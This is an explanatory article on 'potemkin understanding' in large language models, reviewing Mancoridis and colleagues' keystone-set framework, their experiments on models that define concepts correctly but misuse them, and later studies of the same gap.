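# Potemkin understanding in large language models

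## Keystone sets and the definition of a potemkin

A large language model has potemkin understanding of a concept when it correctly answers the questions that would prove understanding in a person, but gets the same concept wrong elsewhere. Marina Mancoridis and Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, Keyon Vafa of Harvard and Bec Weeks of the University of Chicago coined the term in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. The name refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

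The first example from Mancoridis and colleagues concerns rhyme. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it answered correctly that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem about a cat in winter, with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft", which sounds closer to "frost" and "lost" than to "out", the word it had to rhyme with. When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered correctly that it does not. In the researchers' view, no human would give this combination of right and wrong answers.

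The example matters because of how people read test scores. Developers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. Many of the questions come from exams for people, such as the SAT, medical examinations and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams of American high schools. People then take a good score as evidence that the model understands the subject. Researchers used to read machine-learning results more narrowly. If a classifier detected disease well in X-rays, they expected it to do well on more X-rays of the same kind, but did not conclude that it understood vision. Mancoridis and colleagues accept the narrow inference for language models too. A model that gets 95% on one random sample of AP questions should get about 95% on another from the same source. Inferring that it will also do well on other tasks that involve the same concept needs justification.

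An AP exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but teachers trust it to measure students' understanding because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each misunderstanding produces consistent errors. Someone who thinks the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one good question exposes it. Mancoridis and colleagues call the space of human misunderstandings "predictable and sparse", and their framework aims to define that idea precisely.

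### The definitions

In this framework, a concept is a set of rules that describe objects. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules distinguish haiku from other poems. Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809 is a fact rather than a concept, because it does not involve a general rule.

Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is any function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and every member other than f* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

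An examiner cannot check a person's f against f* on every string in X, so they need a smaller set to test. A keystone set S is a minimal subset of X such that if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. Anyone who misunderstands the concept will therefore get at least one string in S wrong. "Minimal" means that removing any string from S would break this property.

F_l is the corresponding set for language models. In Definition 2.1, Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on every string in some keystone set S but f ≠ f*. Each string in X on which f and f* differ is a potemkin.

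The paper's Result is that keystone sets are valid tests of conceptual understanding in language models if F_l = F_h. If every interpretation open to a model is also open to a person, then a model that passes S has an interpretation in F_h, and by the definition of a keystone set that interpretation is f*. The Corollary is that a model with potemkin understanding shows that keystones are invalid tests of understanding in language models. Such a model must also have an interpretation outside F_h, since otherwise it would have failed S. The claim that potemkins are inhuman is therefore part of the definition. Whether a given set of questions really is a keystone set for people is a separate question, and all the empirical claims depend on it.

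### Four strings about haiku

As a toy example, let x1 be the correct definition of a haiku, x2 a 5-7-5 poem, x3 a 5-8-5 poem, and x4 three lines of free length. Suppose that people can have only three interpretations: the correct one, the belief that haiku follow a 5-8-5 pattern, and the belief that any three lines make a haiku.

| Interpretation | x1: correct definition | x2: 5-7-5 poem | x3: 5-8-5 poem | x4: free length |
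|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who believes in 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are exactly three keystone sets here. {x1} is one, because both mistaken people reject the correct definition. {x3} is another, because both accept the 5-8-5 poem. The third is {x2, x4}, which needs both strings because the person who believes in 5-8-5 is wrong about x2 but not x4, while the person who accepts any three lines is wrong about x4 but not x2.

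The model accepts the definition, so it passes {x1}. It accepts the proper haiku and rejects the free lines, so it also passes {x2, x4}. But it accepts the 5-8-5 poem, so it fails {x3}. An examiner who used {x1} or {x2, x4} would credit the model with understanding, and x3 would then be a potemkin. If the examiner used {x3} instead, the model would fail and there would be no potemkin. Yet all three sets are equally good tests of the people in the example.

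Taken literally, Definition 2.1 requires only that the model pass some keystone set, so this model has potemkin understanding whichever examiner tests it. But measuring potemkins requires choosing a keystone set first, and whether the model shows a potemkin depends on that choice.

### Where the formalism strains

The Result gives a sufficient condition, but Mancoridis and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusion as if it were also necessary, so that benchmarks for people are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand things as people do. The weaker condition F_l ⊆ F_h is enough, since a model limited to some of the human mistakes would be as easy to test as a person. A particular keystone set S works for a given model under a still weaker condition, that no wrong interpretation open to that model agrees with f* on all of S. In the haiku case, {x3} meets this condition even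 though the model misunderstands haiku in a way that none of the people do. One potemkin therefore shows that F_l is not contained in F_h and that the keystone set the model passed is a bad test of that model, but it does not show that every keystone set is a bad test of it.

Another difficulty is that the paper defines F_l as the interpretations open to "any possible LLM". Taken literally, this definition means the equality cannot hold. An engineer could train a model to answer any fixed list of questions correctly and the rest at random, so F_l must contain interpretations that no person has. The condition is interesting only when applied to a particular model or family of models.

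Definition 2.1 also requires f to equal f* on every string in X. A model that passed the keystone set but miscounted one syllable in ten thousand poems would therefore have potemkin understanding. The same rule applies to people. Suppose that for each string x, some person could get x wrong and every other string right. A keystone set would have to contain x to catch that person's mistake. Since this holds for every x, the only keystone set would be X itself, which would require the exhaustive test that keystone sets are meant to avoid.

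So the framework has to keep slips out of F_h. There is good precedent for this in *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980), an account of how pupils acquire wrong arithmetic procedures. It separates slips, which are unintended actions, from "bugs", which are precisely definable wrong versions of a procedure, and accepts that a pupil has a bug only if the bug generates the pupil's answers to an entire test. Mancoridis and colleagues don't make this distinction for models, and count any wrong answer after a correct keystone as a potemkin. The problem is less serious because they report error rates, which one slip in ten thousand would hardly change.

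The definition also assumes that a model has an interpretation, meaning one function f that gives a string the same mark whenever anyone asks. But a language model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt. Mancoridis and colleagues note in a footnote that they impose no single way of turning a model's output into a 0 or a 1 (one could, for instance, instruct the model to return one or the other). This choice can determine the value of f. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o's f gives the cat poem a 1 if completing the poem counts as marking it valid, but a 0 if the later verdict on "out" and "soft" counts. The example therefore does not fit a single f, and the paper later reports that models contradict themselves in this way more generally. A natural repair would be to write f(x, p), where p is the prompt, or to let f return a probability. Passing a keystone set would then require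 a threshold, f = f* would require a tolerance, and the choice of both would affect how many potemkins there are.

### How people misunderstand

The best evidence that human misunderstandings are few and structured comes from arithmetic. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published a study of schoolchildren's subtraction errors, summarised by Schoenfeld (1982) in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*. They used the programming term "bug" for a wrong procedure that a child follows as faithfully as a computer would. One common bug is to take the smaller digit in each column from the larger, whichever is on top, so that 143 − 28 comes to 125. Brown and Burton listed nine such procedures and compared them with the answer sheets of 1,325 pupils on a 15-question test. More than 20% of the sheets matched a bug in every answer, and another 20% came close. The comparison also showed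 that 107 pupils could not borrow from zero and had missed all six questions that required it, a pattern that their scores of 60% had not revealed.

Such errors can look random to a teacher. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who, whenever a column produced a carry, wrote down the carried digit and forgot the units digit. His teacher believed for a good part of the school year that he did sums at random. When a question about a family's car journey required him to add 2,975 and 1,828, he answered 3,191, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

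After analysing several thousand tests, Brown and VanLehn were finding only a few new bugs, and nearly all the systematic errors were small departures from the correct procedure. They used the term "star-bug" for a procedure so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no child will ever show it. Star-bugs are the closest thing to potemkins in the older literature. A star-bug is an interpretation outside F_h, and if the keystone set is sound, a potemkin is a sign that the model has such an interpretation.

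This work gives more support to the claim that human misunderstandings are structured than to the claim that they are few. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes a surprisingly large variety of bugs. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors fail on about half of the children they analyse. Subtraction errors are also unusually orderly, because the procedure has definite steps and each can go wrong. It is far from obvious that mistakes about analogy or the sunk cost fallacy, two of the concepts on which Mancoridis and colleagues test models, could be catalogued as neatly.

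Even if they would, an exam proves understanding only if its questions expose the mistakes that people make, and ordinary exams often don't. A bug in someone's method can leave most answers correct. For example, a child who adds each carry to every column on the left, instead of only the next one, will get 328 + 917 wrong but 41 + 9 right. Physics teachers have found the same problem at university level. In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) present a test of the basic Newtonian concept of force and report that conventional teaching does little to change students' commonsense beliefs about it, regardless of the teacher or method. They conclude that students get by on rote memorisation of isolated fragments.

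Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*, for example, describes students who could recite Newton's third law, by which two colliding bodies exert equal forces on each other, and could apply it in numerical problems. Many of them still insisted that a heavy truck exerts a larger force on a light car than the car does on the truck. When Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave the test to his own class, one student asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught her or how she usually thought about these things.

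With "students" changed to "models", that account would describe a potemkin. Her question is also a problem for the formalism, since it suggests that she had two interpretations and was asking which one to use. The physics evidence doesn't refute the claim about structure, because students who get the truck question wrong tend to get it wrong in the same direction, which is why a short test can identify them. But it does weaken the idea that reciting a law, or passing a standard exam on it, amounts to a keystone.

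An algebra study that Schoenfeld also describes supports the same conclusion. John Clement, Jack Lochhead and Elliot Soloway asked college students to write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this University", with S for students and P for professors. Only 63% wrote S = 6P, and between 27% and 32% succeeded on three related problems. The mistakes were highly structured, with more than four fifths of the wrong answers being reversals such as 6S = P. Yet the same students got over 95% of a set of routine algebra questions right, and one who could write none of the equations was doing B+ work in calculus.

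The researchers then gave a similar problem to 17 professional engineers, each with at least ten years' experience, and nine solved it. The next day they asked the same engineers to write a short computer program that calculates one quantity from the other, which requires the same relationship, and all 17 succeeded.

Everyday experience supports the general objection, since people pass exams by memorising definitions and stock problems. The haiku example shows how much this damages the framework. Suppose F_h also includes a person who knows the definition and accepts proper haiku, but accepts the 5-8-5 poem too because she has never learned to count syllables properly. Her row is (1, 1, 1, 0). She differs from f* only on x3, so every keystone set must now contain x3, and {x3} by itself is enough. {x1} and {x2, x4} are no longer keystone sets. The model gives the same answers as she does,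 so it fails the one keystone set that is left, and its potemkin disappears even though the model has not changed.

Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty, granting that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until she has applied it a few times. In one version of their paper, defining a haiku is enough to show understanding, while in the other a few examples are also needed. Both versions use the definition alone as the keystone in their main experiment. Their claim about F_h, that people who can define a haiku very rarely misjudge one, may well be true, but they support it with an appeal to the reader's confidence and some examples, not with data from a sample of people.

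Another way to study the gap between F_l and F_h is to start from the mistakes that people and models make on the same problems. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) do this in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A language model proposes small edits to a correct program for the puzzle, and the researchers keep an edited program only if it reproduces a wrong answer that a person or a model actually gave. On the 400 training puzzles, the edited programs they kept accounted for 52.5% of the human errors they examined, and for between 51.5% and 62.8% of the errors of two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

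Within those halves, the errors of people and models look much alike. Both settle on rules simpler than the right one, and both most often err by tying the answer to the wrong feature of the grid, for instance by picking the rightmost shape when the rule is to pick the least common one. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors and got scores of 0.65 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers did not reliably beat chance for the model configurations that solve more puzzles than people do. But people and models tend to fail on different puzzles. Success rates per puzzle correlate at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model configuration, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the configurations.

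This is only weak evidence against the idea that machine misunderstandings are entirely alien, because the method captures only errors that are a few edits away from a correct program. A misunderstanding that no person could have, the machine's equivalent of a star-bug, would more likely be among the errors that the method failed to reproduce, which the comparison leaves out.

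## Defining a concept and failing to use it

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues took a correct definition as the keystone, then tested whether the model could use the concept it had defined. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts. Twelve are literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine come from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and include the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The other 11 are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing something only because of what one has already put into it.

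Each model defined each concept, and the researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves. A definition of the Shakespearean sonnet, for instance, had to give the rhyme scheme and state that the whole poem is in iambic pentameter. The models got 211 definitions right, or 94.2%.

### Classifying, generating and editing

To test classification, the researchers showed a model an example and asked whether it was a true instance of the concept. They wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions more recent than the models' training data. PhD students in economics wrote the game-theory examples. Each concept in these two domains had five true and five false examples. For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting to a quarrel or worry, and paired each post with two biases. They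 hired psychologists through Upwork, a freelancing site. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of a post showed a given bias, and the researchers treated the majority judgment as the correct answer.

In the generation task, models had to write a new example that met extra constraints. For a literary concept, the example might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". Game-theory prompts set conditions on the payoff table, and prompts about biases required a passage that showed two biases but avoided a third. The researchers marked the literary responses, psychologists marked those about biases, and a computer program checked the games. Each model gave only one response per concept.

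In the editing task, the model had to turn an example of a concept into a non-example, or the reverse. It might fill the gap in an unfinished haiku, change the payoffs of a game, or add one line to a Reddit post to make a bias clearly present or absent. The same markers judged the results.

The potemkin rate is how often a model wrongly answered questions that required it to use a concept it had defined correctly. The rates for classification are doubled.

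| Model | Classify (doubled) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The models got nearly all the definitions right, so the potemkin rate, which leaves out the wrong ones, is close to a plain error rate on the use tasks. With only 13 wrong definitions, the experiment can't show whether models use a concept better when they can define it. It does show that they defined the concepts more accurately than they used them.

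### Reading the scores

Doubling the error rate gives random guessing a score of 1, because a model that flips a coin on every yes-or-no question gets half of them wrong. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, its doubled error rate is the share of questions on which it guesses. The overall classification rate is 0.55 after doubling, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. Classification had the lowest error rate of any task before doubling, although its column has the highest overall figure.

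Generating and editing have no such 50% baseline, so their rates are plain error rates, and 0.40 means that 40% of responses were wrong. Unlike the classification rates, they should not be halved. For example, GPT-4o's rate for generating literary examples is 0.25, which is 3 wrong responses out of 12, and halving it would give one and a half responses.

The main table in the proceedings version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues lists the overall classification rate as 0.44. This must be a misprint, since an average can't be lower than the lowest rate for any single model, which is 0.47. The breakdown by domain in the same version gives 0.55, as does the preprint.

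The overall editing figure of 0.40 mostly reflects results in game theory. That domain supplied 630 of the 791 editing responses, because the researchers collected ten per concept from each model there and only one per concept elsewhere.

### Which tasks cause the errors

Error rates vary as much with the task as with the concept. Claude 3.5 made no errors when it generated or edited examples of biases, but it misclassified about 31% of the Reddit cases. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task, though Gemini misclassified only about 18% of the game-theory examples. Most of the error rates for generation, and for editing outside game theory, are based on about ten responses, so one answer changes the rate by roughly ten percentage points. The paper reports a standard error of zero for Claude's perfect scores, but no errors in 11 responses is compatible with a true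 error rate of more than 20%.

Generating an example also takes more than understanding the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To show understanding, a model had to construct a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in some prompts without repeating any number. A person who fully understood the idea could still need several attempts on paper. Literary prompts could forbid adverbs or pronouns, and according to the proceedings version, responses were marked on whether they followed the constraints, so a good haiku with a forbidden adverb would count as a potemkin.

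One of the constraints looks impossible to meet. For symmetric games, the prompt could require every number in the payoff table to be different, counting both players' payoffs together. But in a symmetric game, what one player gets from a pair of strategies is what the other gets when they swap roles, so every number must appear at least twice. This affects at most one of a model's nine game-theory responses. Claude 3.5 failed only two of the nine, so most of the tasks were feasible, and impossible prompts don't explain most of the failures of Gemini and Qwen2-VL. Those failures are still weak evidence that the models misunderstood the concepts, since constructing a table to meet set constraints is a separate skill.

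Classification has no extra constraints, so it is the better test of the concept, provided the answer key is right, which is doubtful for the biases. In one post, a 19-year-old man describes a girlfriend who guards her phone and says little about herself, and he worries that he isn't good enough for her. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism (assuming that other people's motives are selfish) and the spotlight effect (overestimating how much others notice you). Reasonable people could differ on both. DeepSeek-R1 had a potemkin rate of 0.18 (9% wrong) on classifying game theory but 0.82 (41% wrong) on classifying biases. Six of the seven models had their worst classification rate on the biases, although most of them generated examples of biases well.

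Some of the apparent errors on the biases may therefore be disagreements with a debatable answer key. But excluding the biases lowers the average classification rate only from 0.55 to about 0.49, so the models still got about a quarter of the literary and game-theory examples wrong.

### Would people do better?

The most serious gap in the experiment is that no people took the test, so it can't show that no person would make these errors. The three psychologists' verdicts could have given a rough idea of how people do on the biases, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. No one appears to have published a human baseline for these 32 concepts since.

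Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks aren't too hard for people, and support this with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. Some of these examples are convincing. One model correctly defined an anapest as two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one. Asked to complete a phrase beginning with "Further" to make an anapest, it added "than before", which made the phrase five syllables long instead of three. Another model, asked for a line showing the sunk cost fallacy, wrote, "I don't want to waste any more time arguing about this", which is closer to the opposite.

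Other examples are less clear. To illustrate the spotlight effect, a model wrote a line whose speaker feels that all eyes are on them but knows that they probably aren't. A strict marker would object that someone who knows this isn't overestimating the attention they get, but plenty of people might write the same line. The researchers chose these examples because they look inhuman, so the examples can't show what share of the errors look that way.

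The haiku example also makes the claim about people look safer than it is, because the literary list includes synesis (agreement by meaning instead of grammar), accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants) and anacoluthon (a sudden break in grammatical structure). People would very likely err less than 27% of the time on haiku, but that is much less obvious for synesis.

### Adding questions to the keystone

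Mancoridis and colleagues also used a simulation to test whether a larger keystone would solve the problem. They required a correct definition and k correct classifications, then counted the concept as understood if the model correctly answered ten further use questions. In the proceedings version, the share of concepts understood rises from 0.19 when k is 0 to 0.40 when k is 4, averaged over the models that do better than chance. They call this a modest gain.

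The test is strict, because the wording implies that all ten answers must be right. If errors are independent and a model answers each question correctly with probability p, it passes with probability p¹⁰. A pass rate of 0.19 then corresponds to an accuracy of about 85% per question. A pass rate of 0.40 corresponds to about 91%, so a person who got one question in eleven wrong would also usually fail.

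The figures also suggest that the errors are concentrated in some concepts. The models classified about 73% of all examples correctly, and at that accuracy on every concept they would get ten in a row right only about 4% of the time. The actual starting figure of 0.19 is much higher, so models are probably reliable on some concepts and poor on others. Adding questions to the keystone screens out concepts that a model handles badly, as intended, though four questions don't screen out all of them. The simulation rests on little data, since most concepts had only ten labelled examples. After using four in the keystone, the researchers probably had to reuse or resample the rest.

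### The same gap in newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on models from 2026, but several studies from that year measure similar gaps with other material. The closest in design is *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), in which Ran, Ma and colleagues collected 436 atmospheric science problems from textbooks and had models solve them by writing code. They then made 67 "trap" problems, each by changing one detail of an original problem so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. For example, one trap problem replaces an east wind, which blows from the east, with an eastward wind, which reverses the sign of the answer.

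For each model, Ran and colleagues calculated how often it failed a trap after solving the original. This is close to a potemkin rate, with the original problem as the keystone. Across nine configurations (models with their reasoning mode on or off), the failure rate ranged from 36% for Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning to 3% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro with reasoning. Turning on reasoning lowered the rate for every model they tested both ways, including DeepSeek-V4-flash, where it fell from 21% to 6%.

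The 3% is probably too low, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it. But the improvement also holds among the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The traps are not potemkins in the strict sense, since a student in a hurry could easily misread "eastward". This study has no human baseline either. The results are still good evidence that stronger models are much less likely to apply a familiar method where it no longer works.

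Even strong models sometimes described a quantity correctly and then misused it. In one run, GPT-5.5 noted in its code that a heat flux was an average over a layer of air, then put it into a formula that takes the surface flux, which was twice as large. On another problem, GPT-5.5 with reasoning wrote that it was using the set of coefficients the question required, but calculated with a different set.

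A failure like this could mean that the model doesn't understand the concept, or that it understands but doesn't apply what it knows. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They used short stories in which a character doesn't know something, such as that the groceries have a hidden defect. One question asked about the character's state of mind, another asked what the character would do, and a third asked whether that behaviour was reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about states of mind correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour.

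Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model scored 28.9%, which means it usually chose the wrong answer, as if the character knew what the reader knows. Adding a reminder of the character's state of mind raised the score to 63.2%. Brief extra training on a related question with its answer raised it further, to 69.7%.

Much of the failure therefore depended on the prompt, and this dependence is hard to describe with a single fixed interpretation f. Saxena and colleagues caution that the improvement doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and 63.2% is still not far above guessing. The gap also varies widely between tests. It was at most 8.5 points on a benchmark of longer stories with several characters, and on one about beliefs that change over time, Qwen2.5-7B was better at applying mental states than at identifying them.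 All three of their models were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

Prompting had a weaker effect in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026), which studies markets where rival firms choose where to locate and what to charge. On three of the questions, Singh scored separately whether a model identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 29.6% of its responses but never applied it correctly. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, identified it in 37.0% and applied it correctly in 18.5%. Singh then told the models to state their principles and derive predictions before deciding. GPT-5-mini's identification rate fell to 25.9% and its application rate rose to the same figure, which Singh concludes fully closed the gap.

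That conclusion is too strong. The two rates met partly because GPT-5-mini identified the right principle less often under the new prompt. Singh's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, apparently because it counts the individual responses that had the right principle but the wrong execution. If so, 8 of the 10 responses with the right principle failed under the ordinary prompt, and 4 of 7 failed under the new one. These numbers are small and come from three hard questions. Each question required several steps of inference after the principle, so poor calculation could explain a failure as easily as poor understanding.

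## Whether models agree with their own answers

A model that defines a concept correctly but misuses it may have a slightly wrong idea of the concept and apply it consistently, like a person who believes haiku follow a 5-8-5 pattern. Or it may have conflicting ideas of the concept and use different ones on different occasions. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a conflict incoherence. Error rates can't distinguish these two possibilities, so the researchers tested whether models agree with their own answers.

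### Judging their own examples

The incoherence test used the 32 concepts and seven models of the first experiment, plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model wrote five true and five false examples of every concept, for a total of 2,880. In a separate query, the researchers showed the model each of its examples and asked whether the example was an instance of the concept. A model's answers are inconsistent if, for example, it generates "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then classifies the pair as not a slant rhyme.

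The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which a model contradicts its own answer, so a model that judged at random would score 1. Nobody has to grade the examples, because the score measures only whether the model agrees with itself. A model that wrote haiku with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and then judged them correct, would score 0, the best possible score.

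The overall score was 0.22, which means that the models contradicted themselves on about 11% of the examples. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. (In the proceedings version, Mancoridis and colleagues give scores for six models that differ by at most 0.01.) GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 accounted for over 60% of the contradictions. The other seven models averaged 0.11, or about one contradiction in 18 examples.

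Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models misunderstand concepts partly by using them inconsistently. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that potemkins come from incoherence rather than merely from incorrect understanding. For most of the models, the results don't support this. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself on fewer than 5% of its own examples, but misclassified about 27% of the examples in the first experiment. The comparison is imperfect, since a model asked for an example will probably write a clear one, and two conflicting ideas of a concept may agree on clear cases, but a low rate of self-contradiction still isn't evidence of conflicting ideas.

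Claude 3.5 scored 1.04 on game theory, which is nominally worse than guessing but, with a standard error of 0.10, indistinguishable from it. It contradicted itself on 47 of its 90 examples (52%). That rate is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where it failed 22% of the game-theory generation tasks and misclassified 21% of the game-theory examples. A model contradicts itself only when exactly one of its two answers is wrong, so with those error rates it could happen at most 43% of the time.

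The 22% comes from only nine responses, so chance may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is a bias towards one verdict. A model that rejected every example would contradict itself on all the true examples and none of the false ones, and would score exactly 1 without guessing. Separate results for true and false examples would show whether this happened, but the paper breaks the scores down only by domain.

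### An automated search for potemkins

The incoherence test needs a list of concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a procedure that starts from any benchmark, and they applied it to MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. It has five steps:

1. The model answers an MMLU question, and the researchers continue only if the answer is correct.
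2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. The model answers each new question.
4. The model rewrites each answer to introduce a subtle error, one that a person who knows the concept would notice.
5. In separate queries, the same model grades the original and the spoiled answers as correct or incorrect.

The expected verdict is "correct" for an original answer and "incorrect" for a spoiled one, and any other verdict counts as a potemkin. The spoiled answers are included to detect a model that marks every answer "correct", which would otherwise get a perfect score. Across the nine models, 31% of verdicts differed from the expected one, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62.

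The paper illustrates the procedure with a question about cousins. Claude correctly answered that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about a stranger at a family reunion whose father's grandfather was the brother of your mother's grandfather, and answered that the two of you are third cousins. When asked to grade this answer, Claude marked it wrong.

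The answer was right, so the potemkin in this example is the verdict. The stranger's father's grandfather is the stranger's great-grandfather, and your mother's grandfather is your great-grandfather. If those two men were brothers, their parents are great-great-grandparents to both of you, which makes you third cousins.

### Is the rate a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the procedure can only underestimate how common potemkins are. A model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right (as with the cousins). The procedure misses the cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the true rate should be higher.

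In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to difficult mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. This may be partly because Gemini's errors are harder to spot, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions.

But the argument assumes that every disagreement involves a misunderstanding of the concept, and disagreements can arise in at least four other ways. The model may make a chance error. Its question may be ambiguous, so that two answers are defensible. The researchers found that the questions stayed on the concept, but such questions can still be ambiguous. The attempt to insert an error may fail, in which case the model is right to approve the "spoiled" answer. Finally, the grading prompt instructs the model to accept an answer only if it is completely correct, including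 the reasoning. A model that follows this instruction strictly will reject a right answer because of one loose step in the explanation.

If newer models are a guide, slips probably account for only a small part of the 31%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results on the admission test for American law schools, with five attempts at each question. GPT-5's first answers were right on 97.3% of 1,037 questions, and its majority answers on 99.0%. Taking the majority answer therefore corrected 18 of roughly 28 errors, which suggests that most of the errors were slips, but these slips affected fewer than 2% of the questions. The other three causes are harder to estimate unless a person marks the questions, answers and verdicts.

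Even if every disagreement reflected a misunderstanding, the rate would not be a lower bound on how often a model answers wrongly, which is what the potemkin rate measured in the first experiment. A model could answer every question correctly and still have a high rate because it grades poorly. Let a be the share of answers that are not what the prompt called for (wrong originals, or spoiled answers that are still right), and let j be the share of verdicts that are wrong. A disagreement requires exactly one of these failures, so the share of disagreements d satisfies d ≤ a + j. If d is 0.31, either a or j must be at least 0.155, but the data don't show which.

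The argument also supports only the raw share of disagreements as a lower bound. It implies that at least 31% of the answer-and-verdict pairs contain a failure, but not that 62% do. Yet the paper's table presents the doubled figure as the lower bound. For Gemini 2.0, the table lists 0.86, but the argument supports only 0.43.

### Two measures that disagree

Both tests measure how often a model's verdict conflicts with its own earlier output, so they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

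| Model | Incoherence score | Automated potemkin rate (doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Models with low automated potemkin rates don't necessarily have low incoherence scores. Claude 3.5 has the lowest automated rate but the second-highest incoherence score, while Gemini 2.0 has the highest automated rate and is among the most coherent. The correlation between the two measures is about −0.5, though with only nine models that could easily be chance.

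The most likely reason is that the tasks require different skills. In the incoherence test, the model judges a short example of a named concept. In the automated procedure, it grades a full answer, including the reasoning, and half of the answers contain an error that the model itself tried to make subtle. Finding such an error is closer to proofreading. Gemini 2.0, Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.3 gave unexpected verdicts 41% to 43% of the time, and a model that approved everything would do so 50% of the time. Their high rates may largely reflect missed errors, but the paper doesn't report separate rates for original and altered answers.

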